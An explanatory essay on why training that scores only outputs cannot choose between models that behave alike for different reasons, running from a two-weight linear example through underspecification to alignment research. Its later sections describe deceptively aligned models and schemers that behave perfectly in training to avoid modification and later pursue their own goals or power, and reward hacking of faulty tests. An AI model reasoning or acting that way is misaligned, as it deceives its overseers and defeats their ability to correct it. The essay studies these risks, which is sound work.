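# Why training on outputs cannot choose between models that behave alike for different reasons

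## How training selects a model by its outputs

In machine learning, developers make a program by adjusting it instead of writing out the rules for a task. They start with a program that contains many adjustable numbers, run it on examples, score the results, and change the numbers to improve the score. Nearly all current AI systems, from chatbots to image generators, are made with some version of this procedure. In most versions, the score depends only on the program's outputs, so two programs that give the same outputs on the examples get the same score, even if they arrive at those outputs in different ways.

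This is a difficulty for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Two models can produce the same outputs throughout training and behave differently afterwards, because one shares its developers' goals and the other has some other goal but acts as if it shared theirs. The difficulty also arises without goals or deception, even in a program that only reads the shape and colour of an object.

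### Weights and activations

A model is the program that training adjusts. It takes an input, such as an image or a typed request, and returns an output. Most models today are neural networks, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as layers of connected units that transform an input step by step into more abstract representations. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and the largest language models have hundreds of billions of weights. Training changes the weights. They stay fixed afterward, and the same weights process every input.

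Activations are the values the network computes while turning a particular input into an output, so they differ from input to input. Chris Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), compares a network to a compiled computer program, with the weights as its instructions and the activations as the variables it holds in memory while it runs. Weights and activations together are the model's internals. Anyone with a copy of the network can print them out, but doing so doesn't reveal what they mean.

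A model with two weights is enough to show all of this. Suppose that every object has a shape value and a colour value, both plain numbers, and that the model computes

output = w₁ × shape + w₂ × colour.

Every training object has a shape value of s, a colour value of 3s and a target output of s, where s may be positive or negative. For example, the object (1, 3) has target 1, and (−2, −6) has target −2. The model multiplies the two values by the weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the products, which are called activations. With both weights at 0.5, the object (1, 3) produces activations of 0.5 and 1.5 and an output of 2, which is too high by 1.

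This is a linear model, which makes it about the smallest neural network there is. The section *Linear Regression* of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* explains that such a model amounts to a single artificial neuron.

### How a score changes the weights

A loss is a number that measures how far an output falls from its target, with zero for a perfect match. The usual choice for a model that predicts numbers is the squared loss:

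loss = ½ × (output − target)².

With both weights at 0.5, the loss on (1, 3) is ½ × (2 − 1)² = 0.5. Developers score the whole model by averaging the loss over the training examples. A language model outputs a probability for each possible next word, and the loss is high when the word that actually came next had a low probability.

Gradient descent is the method that turns this score into a change of weights. It works out, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss and how steeply, and then moves each weight a little way in the direction that lowers it. For the linear model, the rule in *Linear Regression* comes down to two lines, in which "error" means output minus target and η (eta) is a small step size that the developer picks in advance:

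w₁ ← w₁ − η × error × shape
w₂ ← w₂ − η × error × colour

For the same object, the error is 1, so a step with η = 0.05 lowers w₁ from 0.5 to 0.45 and w₂, whose input is three times as large, from 0.5 to 0.35. The output on (1, 3) is now 0.45 + 1.05 = 1.5, which halves the error to 0.5. Another step on the same object halves it again, to 0.25. In practice, developers use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a small random batch of examples because computing every step from the whole dataset would take far too long.

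The error multiplies everything else in the update. If the output is exactly on target for every training object, the error is zero, so the update is zero and the weights don't change, whatever their values. Large networks have a more complicated rule, in which the change to one weight depends on the values of many others. Their internals therefore affect how the weights move, but the score that the update is meant to improve depends only on outputs.

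Many tasks have no single correct output to compare with. For these, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries something and receives a reward, a number that is higher for better results. Ajeya Cotra (2021), in a guest post on Holden Karnofsky's blog *Cold Takes*, describes a loop in which developers give the model an example of the task, score its performance, adjust the weights so that the score would have been higher, and repeat this millions or billions of times. The score can come from people who rate the outputs. In mathematics and programming, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, it can come from an automatic check of whether the answer is right. The reward for a coding model might be the number of tests its code passes plus a grade from a second model that imitates human raters.

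All of these are output-only signals, meaning losses, rewards or test scores computed solely from what a model outputs on the inputs it receives. The reasoning that many recent models write before an answer is also output, so a grader that reads it is still working from outputs. A signal is not output-only if its value depends directly on the model's weights or activations.

### Training distribution, deployment and selection

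The training distribution is the range of inputs on which developers train and score a model, and how often each kind of input appears. In the example, every object's colour value is three times its shape value. Some values of s may be common and others rare, but an object such as (1, −3) never appears.

Deployment is the use of the model after training, on inputs that may be different. The boundary is not always sharp, since developers often keep adjusting a model while people are using it. In his 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI alignment researcher Evan Hubinger draws the line according to what is at stake. He counts as training the whole period before the model can take some catastrophic action that feedback would come too late to correct, and deployment begins when it can. For the shape-and-colour model, deployment begins when somebody shows it an object from outside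 the training distribution.

Developers usually hold back some of their examples during training and score the finished model on those. This guards against a model that has only memorised its training examples. It does not help here if the held-back examples come from the same distribution, because every one of them will also have a colour value three times its shape value. D'Amour and Heller (2021) explain in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* that, for one dataset and one network design, many distinct solutions often do equally well on held-back data, and that standard practice treats them as equivalent. They use the term "underspecification" for the gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind and those the training procedure enforces.

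Behavioural selection means choosing between models using a signal that depends only on their outputs. The term comes from *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, 2025), which applies it to the computations inside a single model during reinforcement learning. A model contains many "cognitive patterns", or computations that influence its actions. One such pattern might make a robot reach for rubbish whenever rubbish is near. If reaching for rubbish gets a high reward, training strengthens whichever circuits produced that behaviour, and the pattern gains influence over what the robot does.

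A developer who trains ten models and keeps the one with the best test score is also selecting by outputs. Updating weights is very different from picking among finished models, but as long as both rely only on outputs, neither can distinguish between models that behave alike for different reasons. Developers do sometimes inspect a model's internals before releasing it, as Mallen and Shlegeris mention, and to that extent they are not selecting on behaviour alone.

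"Model class" has two meanings. In statistics, and in *Linear Regression*, it is the whole family of functions that a method can fit, which in the example means every possible pair of weights. Hubinger uses it for a group of models that do well for the same kind of internal reason, so models that care about the developers' goal are in one class and models that only pretend to are in another. A statistician would therefore put a model that relies on shape and a model that relies on colour in the same class, while Hubinger would put them in different ones. Hubinger's meaning is the relevant one here because the question is about choosing between internal processes.

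### Three models with the same score

On a training object the shape value is s and the colour value is 3s, so the output is w₁ × s + w₂ × 3s, or s × (w₁ + 3w₂). This equals the target s for every object exactly when

w₁ + 3w₂ = 1.

One equation cannot determine two weights, so the pairs of weights that satisfy it form a straight line, and every point on that line is a model with zero loss. *Linear Regression* gives the general rule that when one input feature is redundant given the others, infinitely many sets of weights reach the same minimum loss. Colour is redundant here because an object's shape value determines its colour value.

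One point on the line is the shape-only model, which has weights (1, 0) and ignores colour. Another is the colour-only model, which has weights (0, 1/3), ignores shape and divides the colour value by three. A third is the mixed model, which has weights (0.1, 0.3) and uses both shape and colour, though nine tenths of its output on a training object comes from colour.

We can now show all three an object with the colour reversed, (1, −3). It has the shape of the training object (1, 3) and the colour of the training object (−1, −3), a combination that never occurs in training.

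| Model | Weights (w₁, w₂) | Output on (1, 3) | Output on (−2, −6) | Output on the reversed object (1, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | (1, 0) | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Colour only | (0, 1/3) | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Mixed | (0.1, 0.3) | 1 | −2 | −0.8 |

In each of the two columns for training objects, all the models give the same output, and they would also agree on any other training object. In the last column, the shape-only and colour-only models give opposite answers, and the mixed model's answer is close to the colour-only model's. Other models with zero loss can give more extreme answers. The output on the reversed object is w₁ − 3w₂, and zero loss requires 3w₂ = 1 − w₁, so the output is 2w₁ − 1. Since w₁ can be any number, a model with a perfect training score can give any output on this object.

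The training target was s, the shape value, but "a third of the colour value" describes the same targets equally well. A developer who had colour in mind would have written down the same numbers. We therefore can't tell from the data which of the two the developer meant, or which model's answer to the reversed object is the mistake, even though the shape-only model returns s.

The example is an arithmetical version of a picture that Hubinger shows in his talk and credits to Cotra. A network is trained on two labelled groups, blue objects of one shape and red objects of another, and is then given the same shapes with the colours swapped. It could sort the new objects by shape or by colour, since both rules fit the training labels. Cotra's own version uses an invented word. The reader sees several red objects of one shape, learns that they are all "thneebs", and has to decide whether a new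 object with the same shape or one with the same colour is a thneeb. Most people go by shape, but Cotra reports that neural networks usually go by colour. She does not count this as an error in the network's reasoning, because the training procedure starts from different assumptions and nobody can prove that the human assumption is the right one.

Sorting a few coloured shapes wrongly does little harm, but goal misgeneralisation can be more serious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it in its glossary as a training failure in which a system learns a goal that is consistent with its training data but generalises wrongly to new data. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the post on behavioural selection, argues that identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it. The equivalent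 of the reversed object is then any situation in which doing what the developers want first differs from doing what earned a good score.

Training nevertheless ends with one particular set of weights. The networks in Cotra's example went by colour, although one that went by shape would have earned the same score. Something other than the score must therefore determine which of these models training produces.

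## What "equally good but internally different" means

The shape-only and colour-only models agree on every training object but not on the reversed one, so they compute different functions. Other pairs of models agree on every possible input. Still others produce different outputs even in training but happen to earn the same score. "Equally good but internally different" could describe all three kinds of pairs, and an argument that holds for one kind may not hold for another.

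### Four grades of equivalence

Two models with different weights can compute the same function, meaning that they give the same output for every input. Any change to the two-weight model's weights alters its output on some object, but the weights of a network with a hidden layer (a layer of units between input and output) can change without affecting any output. Suppose that the first layer multiplies the shape value by 2 and the second multiplies the result by 0.5. Changing these weights to 4 and 0.25 leaves every output the same, and so does swapping two hidden units along with their connections. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) lists reordering and rescaling among the symmetries that make it almost always impossible to work out a network's weights from its behaviour.

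Two models can also compute the same function with different algorithms. To sum the whole numbers from 1 to 100, one program might add them one at a time, and another might calculate 100 × 101 ÷ 2. Both return 5,050, but by very different steps. Rescaling a network's weights is a much smaller change, because the network still goes through the same steps with different numbers.

The shape-only and colour-only models are equivalent in a looser sense, because they give the same outputs on the training distribution but not elsewhere. The same is true of the pair that matters most in alignment, a model that shares its developers' goals and a model that only acts as if it does.

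In the loosest sense, two models are equally good if they get the same score, even though their outputs differ. In the shape-and-colour example, weights of (1.1, 0) make every output 10% too large and weights of (0.9, 0) make every output 10% too small, so both have the same squared loss. Two image classifiers can each get one picture in twenty wrong but make their mistakes on different pictures. You can tell such models apart by comparing their outputs.

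### Near-optimal predictors and underspecification

The informal idea of underspecification has a formal version in D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. It begins with a set F of functions from which a pipeline picks one, where a pipeline is the whole procedure that trains a model and checks it on held-back data. The risk of a function f is its expected loss on the training distribution P:

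R_P(f) = the average of loss(f(X), Y) over examples (X, Y) drawn from P.

F* is the set of functions in F with similar, near-optimal risk. A pipeline is underspecified if it could return many different members of F*. The definition does not specify how close to optimal the risk must be. In the shape-and-colour example, F contains a function for every pair of weights, and if we require zero loss, F* is the line w₁ + 3w₂ = 1.

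Since F* depends only on risk, it includes models that earn the same score with different outputs as well as models that agree throughout training. It can't represent the two closer grades because its members are functions, so two networks that compute the same function count as one member, however different they are inside. This suits D'Amour and colleagues, whose experiments look for differences with observable consequences.

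They also separate underspecification from cases in which the unwanted model simply scores better. Doctors sometimes draw in surgical ink around skin lesions they judge to be cancerous. A model trained on photographs of those lesions gets a lower loss by using the ink than by ignoring it, so the two solutions are not tied. The model that uses the ink will then do badly on photographs without it. In an underspecified pipeline, a model that relies on the right features is already in F*, but the pipeline may return another member of F* instead.

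### Models that are close in KL divergence

Language models output probabilities, so comparing two of them requires a measure of distance between probabilities. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If p(x) is the true probability of a string x and q(x) is the probability that a model gives it, then

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) × log(p(x) / q(x)),

where the sum runs over all strings that can occur. The divergence is zero if q matches p and positive otherwise. A language model's average loss on fresh text is this divergence plus a constant that depends only on the text, so training that lowers the loss also lowers the divergence.

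The factor p(x) gives rare strings little weight. Suppose that one text in a million opens with a certain question, that p continues it with "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time, and that q reverses these probabilities. If p and q agree about everything else, the divergence is 0.000001 × (0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9)), which is less than two millionths. The two models would usually give opposite answers to the question, but a developer comparing their losses would see almost no difference. If the question never came up, the difference would be zero.

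Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, use this to distinguish three kinds of non-identifiability, or ways in which observations can fail to determine a model:

- Functional non-identifiability arises when some prompts have zero probability. Models that differ only in how they continue those prompts have the same loss, and an infinite amount of training text would not separate them.
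- ε-non-identifiability (epsilon) covers prompts that are possible but very rare. A property of p is ε-non-identifiable if some q lacks that property even though KL(p‖q) is no more than a small number ε.
- Parameter non-identifiability means that different weights give the same function.

Their example of the ε version is in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. They start with a distribution p that provably has this ability when the prompt contains enough examples. They then build q by copying p everywhere except after prompts laid out as a series of n worked examples. After those prompts, they make the second most likely answer slightly more likely than the first, so q gets the task wrong. Text with this layout becomes exponentially less probable as n grows, so the divergence falls below any given ε once n is large enough. The proof shows that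 such a q exists, but not that training would produce it.

The three notions line up with the four grades roughly as follows.

| Grade | Inputs that separate the models | Nearest term in Reizinger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Same function, different weights | None | Parameter non-identifiability |
| Same function, different algorithm | None | Parameter non-identifiability |
| Same outputs on the training distribution only | Only inputs from outside it | Functional non-identifiability |
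| Same score, different outputs | Some inputs from the training distribution | ε-non-identifiability, if the scores are nearly equal |

The loosest grade, in the last row, does not apply to language models at the lowest possible loss, which leaves only the other three. These models have a divergence of exactly zero, so they assign the right probabilities to everything that can occur in training and cannot disagree on any of it.

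### Three models of one small language

To show that this happens in a trained network, Reizinger and colleagues used a language with only two letters, a and b. A string belongs to the language, written aⁿbⁿ, if it obeys two rules: it has as many a's as b's, and all the a's come before the b's. For example, aabb and aaabbb both belong to it.

A prompt such as abaa has already broken the rule about order, so it never occurs in training and no continuation can make it grammatical. A model can still equalize the numbers of a's and b's by adding two b's, which is called rule extrapolation. The training loss is the same whether or not a model does this. The test prompts were all 256 strings of eight letters, only five of which can begin a grammatical string.

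The experiment trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, in three ways. Ordinary training used only grammatical strings. "Oracle" training added a second loss term for impossible prompts, with continuations that made the letter counts match. "Adversarial" training also added impossible prompts, but with continuations that left one letter too many.

| Training | Loss on held-back strings | Impossible prompts continued so that the numbers match |
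|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% (average of 20 runs) |
| Oracle | 0.0199 | 83% |
| Adversarial | 0.0223 | 0% |

The three losses are only approximately equal, though Reizinger and colleagues describe them as the same minimal loss. The oracle models' loss is about 7% lower than that of the ordinary models, a small gap compared with the one between 0% and 83%.

The oracle and adversarial models were also trained on impossible prompts, which ordinary training never includes. They show that models this different can have almost the same loss. An untrained network scores zero on the same test, so ordinary training leads to matching numbers fairly often, even though the loss does not reward it. Individual runs scored between 33.9% and 62.9% and differed only in their random seed.

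A follow-up, *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024), compared five network designs on six such languages and found that none extrapolated best on all of them. One of its results is closer to the loosest grade, because the designs gave different outputs on ordinary inputs despite scoring nearly the same. In a language whose strings start with b and contain an even number of a's, three designs reached test losses of 0.274, 0.276 and 0.277. On prompts that occur in the language, they kept the number of a's even in 63%, 93% and 39% of their continuations. The comparison is rough, since the results varied a lot between runs and the paper reports the lowest loss and the highest accuracy, which may come from different points in training.

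### When do two models use different algorithms?

"Same function, different algorithm" is the hardest grade to pin down. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagines an extreme case, a machine that takes a Turing test. In this test, a judge types messages and tries to work out whether a person is replying. The test has a time limit, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Programmers list in advance every conversation in which the machine's replies are sensible. At each turn, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line.

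This machine could discuss anything the judge brought up. Block argues that it would have no intelligence at all, because it only searches a list. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how a system produces it. We could fill the list with the replies of a chatbot that always gives the same reply to the same exchange. The machine and the chatbot would then compute the same function for conversations within the time limit, so no such conversation could distinguish them.

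Nobody could build such a list. Even a single message of 100 characters, using only 26 letters and a space, has about 10¹⁴³ possible forms, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This doesn't affect Block's argument, which requires only that the list be possible in principle. It does matter for training, because no network could hold the list, so a tie between it and another model with the same outputs never arises.

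A list is feasible for small tasks. One example is modular addition, which wraps round, as when a three-hour meeting starting at 10 ends at 1. The numbers 0 to 58 give only 3,481 sums. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers on these sums and found two procedures, neither of which is a list.

Both procedures first place the numbers at equal distances around a circle. On an ordinary clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The "clock" procedure adds the angles to get 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, where 1 is. To add angles using coordinates, the network has to multiply the coordinates together. The "pizza" procedure instead takes the point halfway between the two numbers. For every pair that adds up to 1, this midpoint lies on the same line through the centre, so the network only needs to find which slice of the circle the midpoint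 is in. It can do that with averages and absolute values, without multiplying.

Each procedure gives every candidate answer c a score, called a logit, and the network answers with the highest. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the logits for a + b are

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

Both formulas give their highest value when c is the correct sum. The extra factor in the pizza formula is the distance from the centre of the circle to the midpoint between the two numbers being added. On the clock face, the pizza procedure gives the correct answer to 6 + 7 a logit of 0.97 and the correct answer to 10 + 3 only 0.26, whereas the clock procedure gives both a logit of 1. For 1 + 7, the two numbers are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre and the pizza procedure gives every answer a logit of zero. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly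 opposite, and the networks also combine several circles on which the numbers come in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues restricted their pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%.

The two procedures therefore compute the same function only if the output is just the final answer. A grader who sees only that answer gives both networks the same score. A loss computed from the logits can differ, because the pizza network's logits favor the correct answer more strongly for some sums than for others. The grade that a pair of models belongs to depends on how much of the output the training signal uses.

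Researchers also dispute whether clock and pizza are two different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, treat them as two ways of carrying out a single, more abstract procedure, in which groups of units each narrow down the answer and the network combines the results. They compare this to a standard method for searching a graph, which is the same method whether the programmer stores the data in a linked list or a queue.

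In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues downloaded the networks that Zhong and colleagues had released and examined the values in the first layer after attention, where the clock and pizza procedures should produce different values. The supposed clock network had the same flat disc of midpoints as the pizza network. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in training.

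If they are right, the two networks in the best-known example of different algorithms for one task actually learned the same algorithm. The grade still has clear examples, since nobody would say that Block's list and a chatbot work the same way. But there seems to be no general rule for how much two procedures must differ to count as two, and people who describe the same networks at different levels of detail can reasonably give different answers.

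### A skull drawn in two ways

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why internal differences matter by comparing two networks that draw the same image of a skull. Each network takes the position of one pixel and returns its colour, so the finished image shows the network's output for every pixel.

The first network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing the ones they liked as parents of the next generation. Nobody had set out to make a skull. Kumar and colleagues built the second network with the same arrangement of units but random starting weights, then trained it by gradient descent to copy the first network's output. The two images look identical.

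Every hidden unit also has a value at every pixel, so its activity can be displayed as an image. In the Picbreeder network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the hidden images are an irregular patchwork, and symmetry appears only at the output.

Kumar and colleagues call the second arrangement a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means the network handles one concept, such as the shape shared by both sides of the face, with several disconnected pieces. "Entangled" means features that should be independent affect one another. The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which each regularity appears once and independent features stay separate.

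They then varied single weights and redrew the image. In the Picbreeder network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, such changes distorted the whole picture. They selected the published examples to show each network at its best, but also released the full set.

It is less clear that large language models are built like the second skull. GPT-3, from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but answered 10 each time for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. This suggests that the model counts different things with separate machinery. However, an ordinary test could catch that wrong answer, and Kumar and colleagues accept that such signs can fade as models get larger.

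### Does it matter if no input reveals the difference?

Even if two models give the same output on every possible input, an internal difference between them can matter if someone later changes their weights. Developers do this when they fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on new data or with a new loss.

A slightly larger version of the shape-and-colour model shows how. It has one hidden unit for shape and one for colour:

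output = a × (b × shape) + c × (d × colour).

In network A, a and b are 1 and c and d are 0. In network B, a, b and d are 1 and c is 0. Both networks return the shape value of any object, but only B's hidden layer also contains the colour value, which its output layer does not use.

Now a developer fine-tunes both networks on the object (1, 3) with a new target of 2. With a step size of 0.05, one step of gradient descent raises a and b to 1.05 in both. A's colour weights stay at zero, because each one's update is proportional to the other's value. In B, c rises to 0.15. For the reversed object (1, −3), both networks returned 1 before this step, but now A returns about 1.10 and B about 0.65. The same training step moved their outputs in opposite directions, and no test of their outputs beforehand could have predicted this.

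Damaging the weights can also reveal the difference. If we add 0.1 to c in the original networks, A's outputs don't change, but B's output on (1, 3) rises from 1 to 1.3. Braun and colleagues prove more generally that a two-layer linear network can solve a task with almost any pattern of hidden activations, and they illustrate this with a network whose hidden activations form the shape of an elephant. Requiring such a network to withstand noise in its weights forces it to use activations that reflect the structure of the task, while requiring it to withstand noise in its inputs doesn't narrow the choice.

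The evidence from larger networks is more limited. Reizinger and colleagues cite an experiment in which transformers with the same loss before fine-tuning differed by 10% in accuracy afterwards, but having the same loss is a much weaker condition than giving the same output for every input.

There is a good case that these internal differences don't matter much. If nobody alters the weights, a difference that no input reveals will never affect anyone who uses the model. Many differences, such as the order of the hidden units, are too trivial to affect anything later, and more substantial ones may have only small effects. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence (2026)* describes networks with different training histories that came to behave similarly after the same final training but kept internal traces of their earlier training. New classifiers trained on the two sets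 of internal activations did practically equally well with plenty of data and differed modestly with little.

How reassuring this is depends on whether the models agree everywhere. We can check every pixel of the skull and all 3,481 sums, but we can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts for a language model. Two language models that seem to be the same function may agree only on the prompts that someone has tried.

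## Different motives that produce the same good behaviour

When two tied models differ internally, alignment researchers worry most about a difference in motive. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* defines a motivation for X as a computation inside the model that favours actions predicted to lead to X. This definition is a tool for predicting what the model will do, and doesn't imply that the network contains anything resembling a human wish. Words such as "goal" and "want" are shorthand for this kind of computation.

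### Hubinger's three classes

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger compares three classes of model that all behave perfectly in training. He assumes the training is extremely thorough. In one experiment he mentions, researchers trained an agent to collect a gold coin in a video game, but the coin was always at the edge of the screen, so the agent learned to go right instead. Developers can correct this by moving the coin. Hubinger imagines them doing the same for every mistaken goal, a process called adversarial training, until only a model that fully understands what they want can get a perfect score. No real training gets that far, but the assumption is useful because it rules out ignorance as an explanation for any remaining difference between the models.

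A model can understand what its developers want without sharing the goal. Hubinger illustrates this with an analogy he credits to Shlegeris, in which the developer is the Christian God and the desired behaviour is following the Bible. Jesus Christ, who represents an internally aligned model, follows the Bible because he has the same values as God. Martin Luther, who represents a corrigibly aligned model, follows it because he cares about the Bible, so he studies it to learn what to do. Blaise Pascal, who represents a deceptively aligned model, would rather do mathematics but follows it exactly to stay out of hell.

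Suppose developers train a model to summarise hospital records and want every summary to list the patient's allergies. The internally aligned model aims to write complete summaries, and its weights already specify what a complete summary contains. It finds the allergies in the record and lists them.

The corrigibly aligned model's goal is to do what its developers want, so it needs a way to find out what that is, which Hubinger calls a pointer. If the pointer leads to the model's written instructions, the model reads them, infers that the developers want allergies in the summary, and lists them.

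The deceptively aligned model has a different goal, such as collecting as many gold coins as possible over the long run. It infers that it is in training, that a low score would change its weights, and that the changed model might not care about coins. So it works out what the developers want and lists the allergies.

All three write the same summary for every training record, but different events in deployment would make them behave differently. If the hospital decides to keep allergies in a separate file, the corrigibly aligned model reads the new instructions and leaves them out. The internally aligned model goes on listing them, because its goal never included following the hospital's wishes. If somebody slips forged instructions into a record, the corrigibly aligned model may obey them. Hubinger compares it to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which is usually its mother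 but could be a person. Thorough training would have corrected the pointer for any forgery it included, so only a new kind of forgery could cause this failure. The deceptively aligned model lists the allergies until it predicts that some other action would bring it more coins and that nobody could retrain it in time.

The line between internal and corrigible alignment is less clear when developers simply want the model to follow instructions, which Mallen and Shlegeris say is the usual aim today. A model whose own goal is to follow instructions seems to meet both definitions. Hubinger still treats the two as distinct, and denies that a corrigibly aligned model becomes internally aligned as it learns more. Such a model has a reason not to adopt its current understanding of the developers' wishes as a fixed goal, because that understanding could be wrong.

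### Where the deceptive class comes from

The names of all three classes come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Hubinger and colleagues. It is about mesa-optimizers, its name for trained models that themselves search for actions that serve some goal. Its example of deception is a robot on a three-by-three grid. The robot starts in the bottom left corner, and training rewards it for reaching corner A, at the top left, in as few steps as possible. But the robot's own goal is to reach corner B, at the top right, in as many episodes as it can.

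The robot knows that only the first two of its five episodes are training, and that if it makes a wrong move in either, training will replace its goal with reaching A. If it goes straight to B, it gets there once and then goes to A in the remaining episodes. If it goes to A in both training episodes, its goal doesn't change, and it can go to B in the other three. The robot therefore reaches B most often by behaving perfectly until training ends.

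This reasoning depends on three conditions. The robot's goal must extend beyond the next change to its weights, because a robot that cared only about the current episode would go to B immediately. It must also know what training selects for, or it would have no reason to give up B for now. Finally, it must expect the threat of modification to end, since otherwise pretending would never get it to B. The paper treats whether a model could meet these conditions separately from whether one is likely to.

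The example also assumes that the robot can tell when training is over. Suppose that it can't, and that it goes to B with the same probability p in every episode until something modifies it. Its expected number of visits to B is

1 − (1 − p)² + 3p(1 − p)².

The first two terms give the chance that the robot goes to B during training, which earns exactly one visit. The last term covers the three deployment episodes if it gets through training unmodified. The total is highest when p is 5/9, or about 0.56, although the paper gives about 0.61. Gambling like this beats always going to B, but the robot would give itself away during training about four times in five, so it would not tie with a robot that wanted A. To get a perfect score, a deceptive model has to recognise deployment or, as the paper suggests, wait for an opportunity too rare to be likely in training.

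Once a deceptive model behaves perfectly, its goal makes no difference to its outputs in training, so the score creates no pressure to change that goal. The paper describes the goal as "crystallizing", though random drift or a pressure towards simpler or faster models might still alter it.

### Saints, sycophants and schemers

In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, Cotra divides models differently, comparing developers to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child can judge applicants only by an interview or a work trial, and the trial represents training. Some applicants are saints, who want to help. Others are sycophants, who want to please the child in the short term or satisfy the letter of the instructions. The rest are schemers, who want the company for their own purposes.

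Cotra's schemers are Hubinger's deceptively aligned models. Her saints cover both of his other classes, because she does not distinguish an adult who already shares the child's interests from one who sets out to learn them. Her sycophants don't match any of his classes.

A sycophant can score better than a saint in training. One of Cotra's examples is a model that gives financial advice and earns approval when customers make money. It might learn to put them into Ponzi schemes, which appear to pay excellent returns. Evaluators who believed the returns would prefer this to honest advice, so the sycophant and the saint would give different outputs, and the sycophant would score higher. They would score equally only if the evaluators approved of exactly the right behaviour.

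Hubinger thinks adversarial training would expose a model that cared about the reward itself, even if the evaluators were perfect. Developers could change the reward recorded in the computer while leaving their instructions the same, then check which of the two the model responded to. This would catch a model that wanted a particular record of its reward, but not one that wanted whatever reward actually drives its training, because passing the test earns that reward too.

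Hubinger's classes therefore seem to omit a motive that could survive even the training he imagines. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe the same ambiguity in current training, where a model that pursues the grader's judgement behaves identically to one that pursues the intended objective whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

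### When the reward has flaws

Mallen and Shlegeris ask which motives would earn the most reward, whether or not the reward matches what the developers intended. If some of a coding model's tests contain mistakes, the model gets more reward by passing those too. Mallen and Shlegeris's three groups share whatever behaviour training rewards, including exploiting flaws like this, so the shared behaviour need not be good.

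One way to sort motives is by their place in a chain of causes. A model's actions lead to results such as passed tests, the results lead to reward, and the reward gives the computations behind those actions more influence over the model in deployment. That influence has further consequences.

- Fitness-seekers want the influence itself or something just before it in the chain, such as reward.
- Schemers want a consequence of the influence, such as the power to make paperclips for years to come.
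- Kludges are bundles of narrower motives, most of which aim at things earlier in the chain. One might be to pass every test, including the faulty ones, and another to please the grader. With the right balance between them, they also earn the maximum reward.

A model that only wants to write correct code is not in any of these groups. It fails the faulty tests, so it scores lower than the others unless the reward is accurate. Mallen and Shlegeris don't rule out such a model, because real training stops well short of the maximum score and some unintended motives could make up the difference.

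In deployment, they expect schemers to try to gain power, since power helps with almost any long-term goal. Fitness-seekers would probably keep doing whatever seems likely to be rewarded or to keep them in use. Their exact motive would still matter if, for example, developers credibly offered a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A model that wants reward would accept, even if it knew that the developers would then try to remove this tendency, while a model that wants to stay influential would refuse, so as not to expose its motives. Kludges are the hardest to predict. Some might try to take over the world if they had the chance, while others would behave much as they did in training.

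The three schemes overlap only in part.

| What the model wants | Hubinger | Cotra | Mallen and Shlegeris |
|---|---|---|---|
| What its developers want | Internally aligned | Saint | Intended motive, which ties only if the reward is accurate |
| To find out what they want and do it | Corrigibly aligned | Saint | Intended motive, which ties only if the reward is accurate |
| Reward or approval | No class | Sycophant | Fitness-seeker |
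| Something else, later | Deceptively aligned | Schemer | Schemer |
| Many narrow things | No class | No class | Kludge |

### Are the classes exhaustive?

An audience member asked Hubinger whether his three classes were the only possibilities, and he said they were not. *Fitness-Seekers*, a later post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, likewise describes fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges as "central but non-exhaustive".

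Mallen and Shlegeris mention some other possibilities. A "wireheader" wants certain patterns in its own activations, which training has tied to success roughly as evolution tied human pleasure to food. Another model might want to do what its developers want but be wrong about what that is. If it loses reward for refusing to write code that merely prints the answer a faulty test expects, training could make it want to cheat, or it could make it believe that the developers approve of such code. Both changes produce the same code in training, but only the model with the false belief would stop if the developers convinced it that they don't approve.

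### Can one model have several of these motives?

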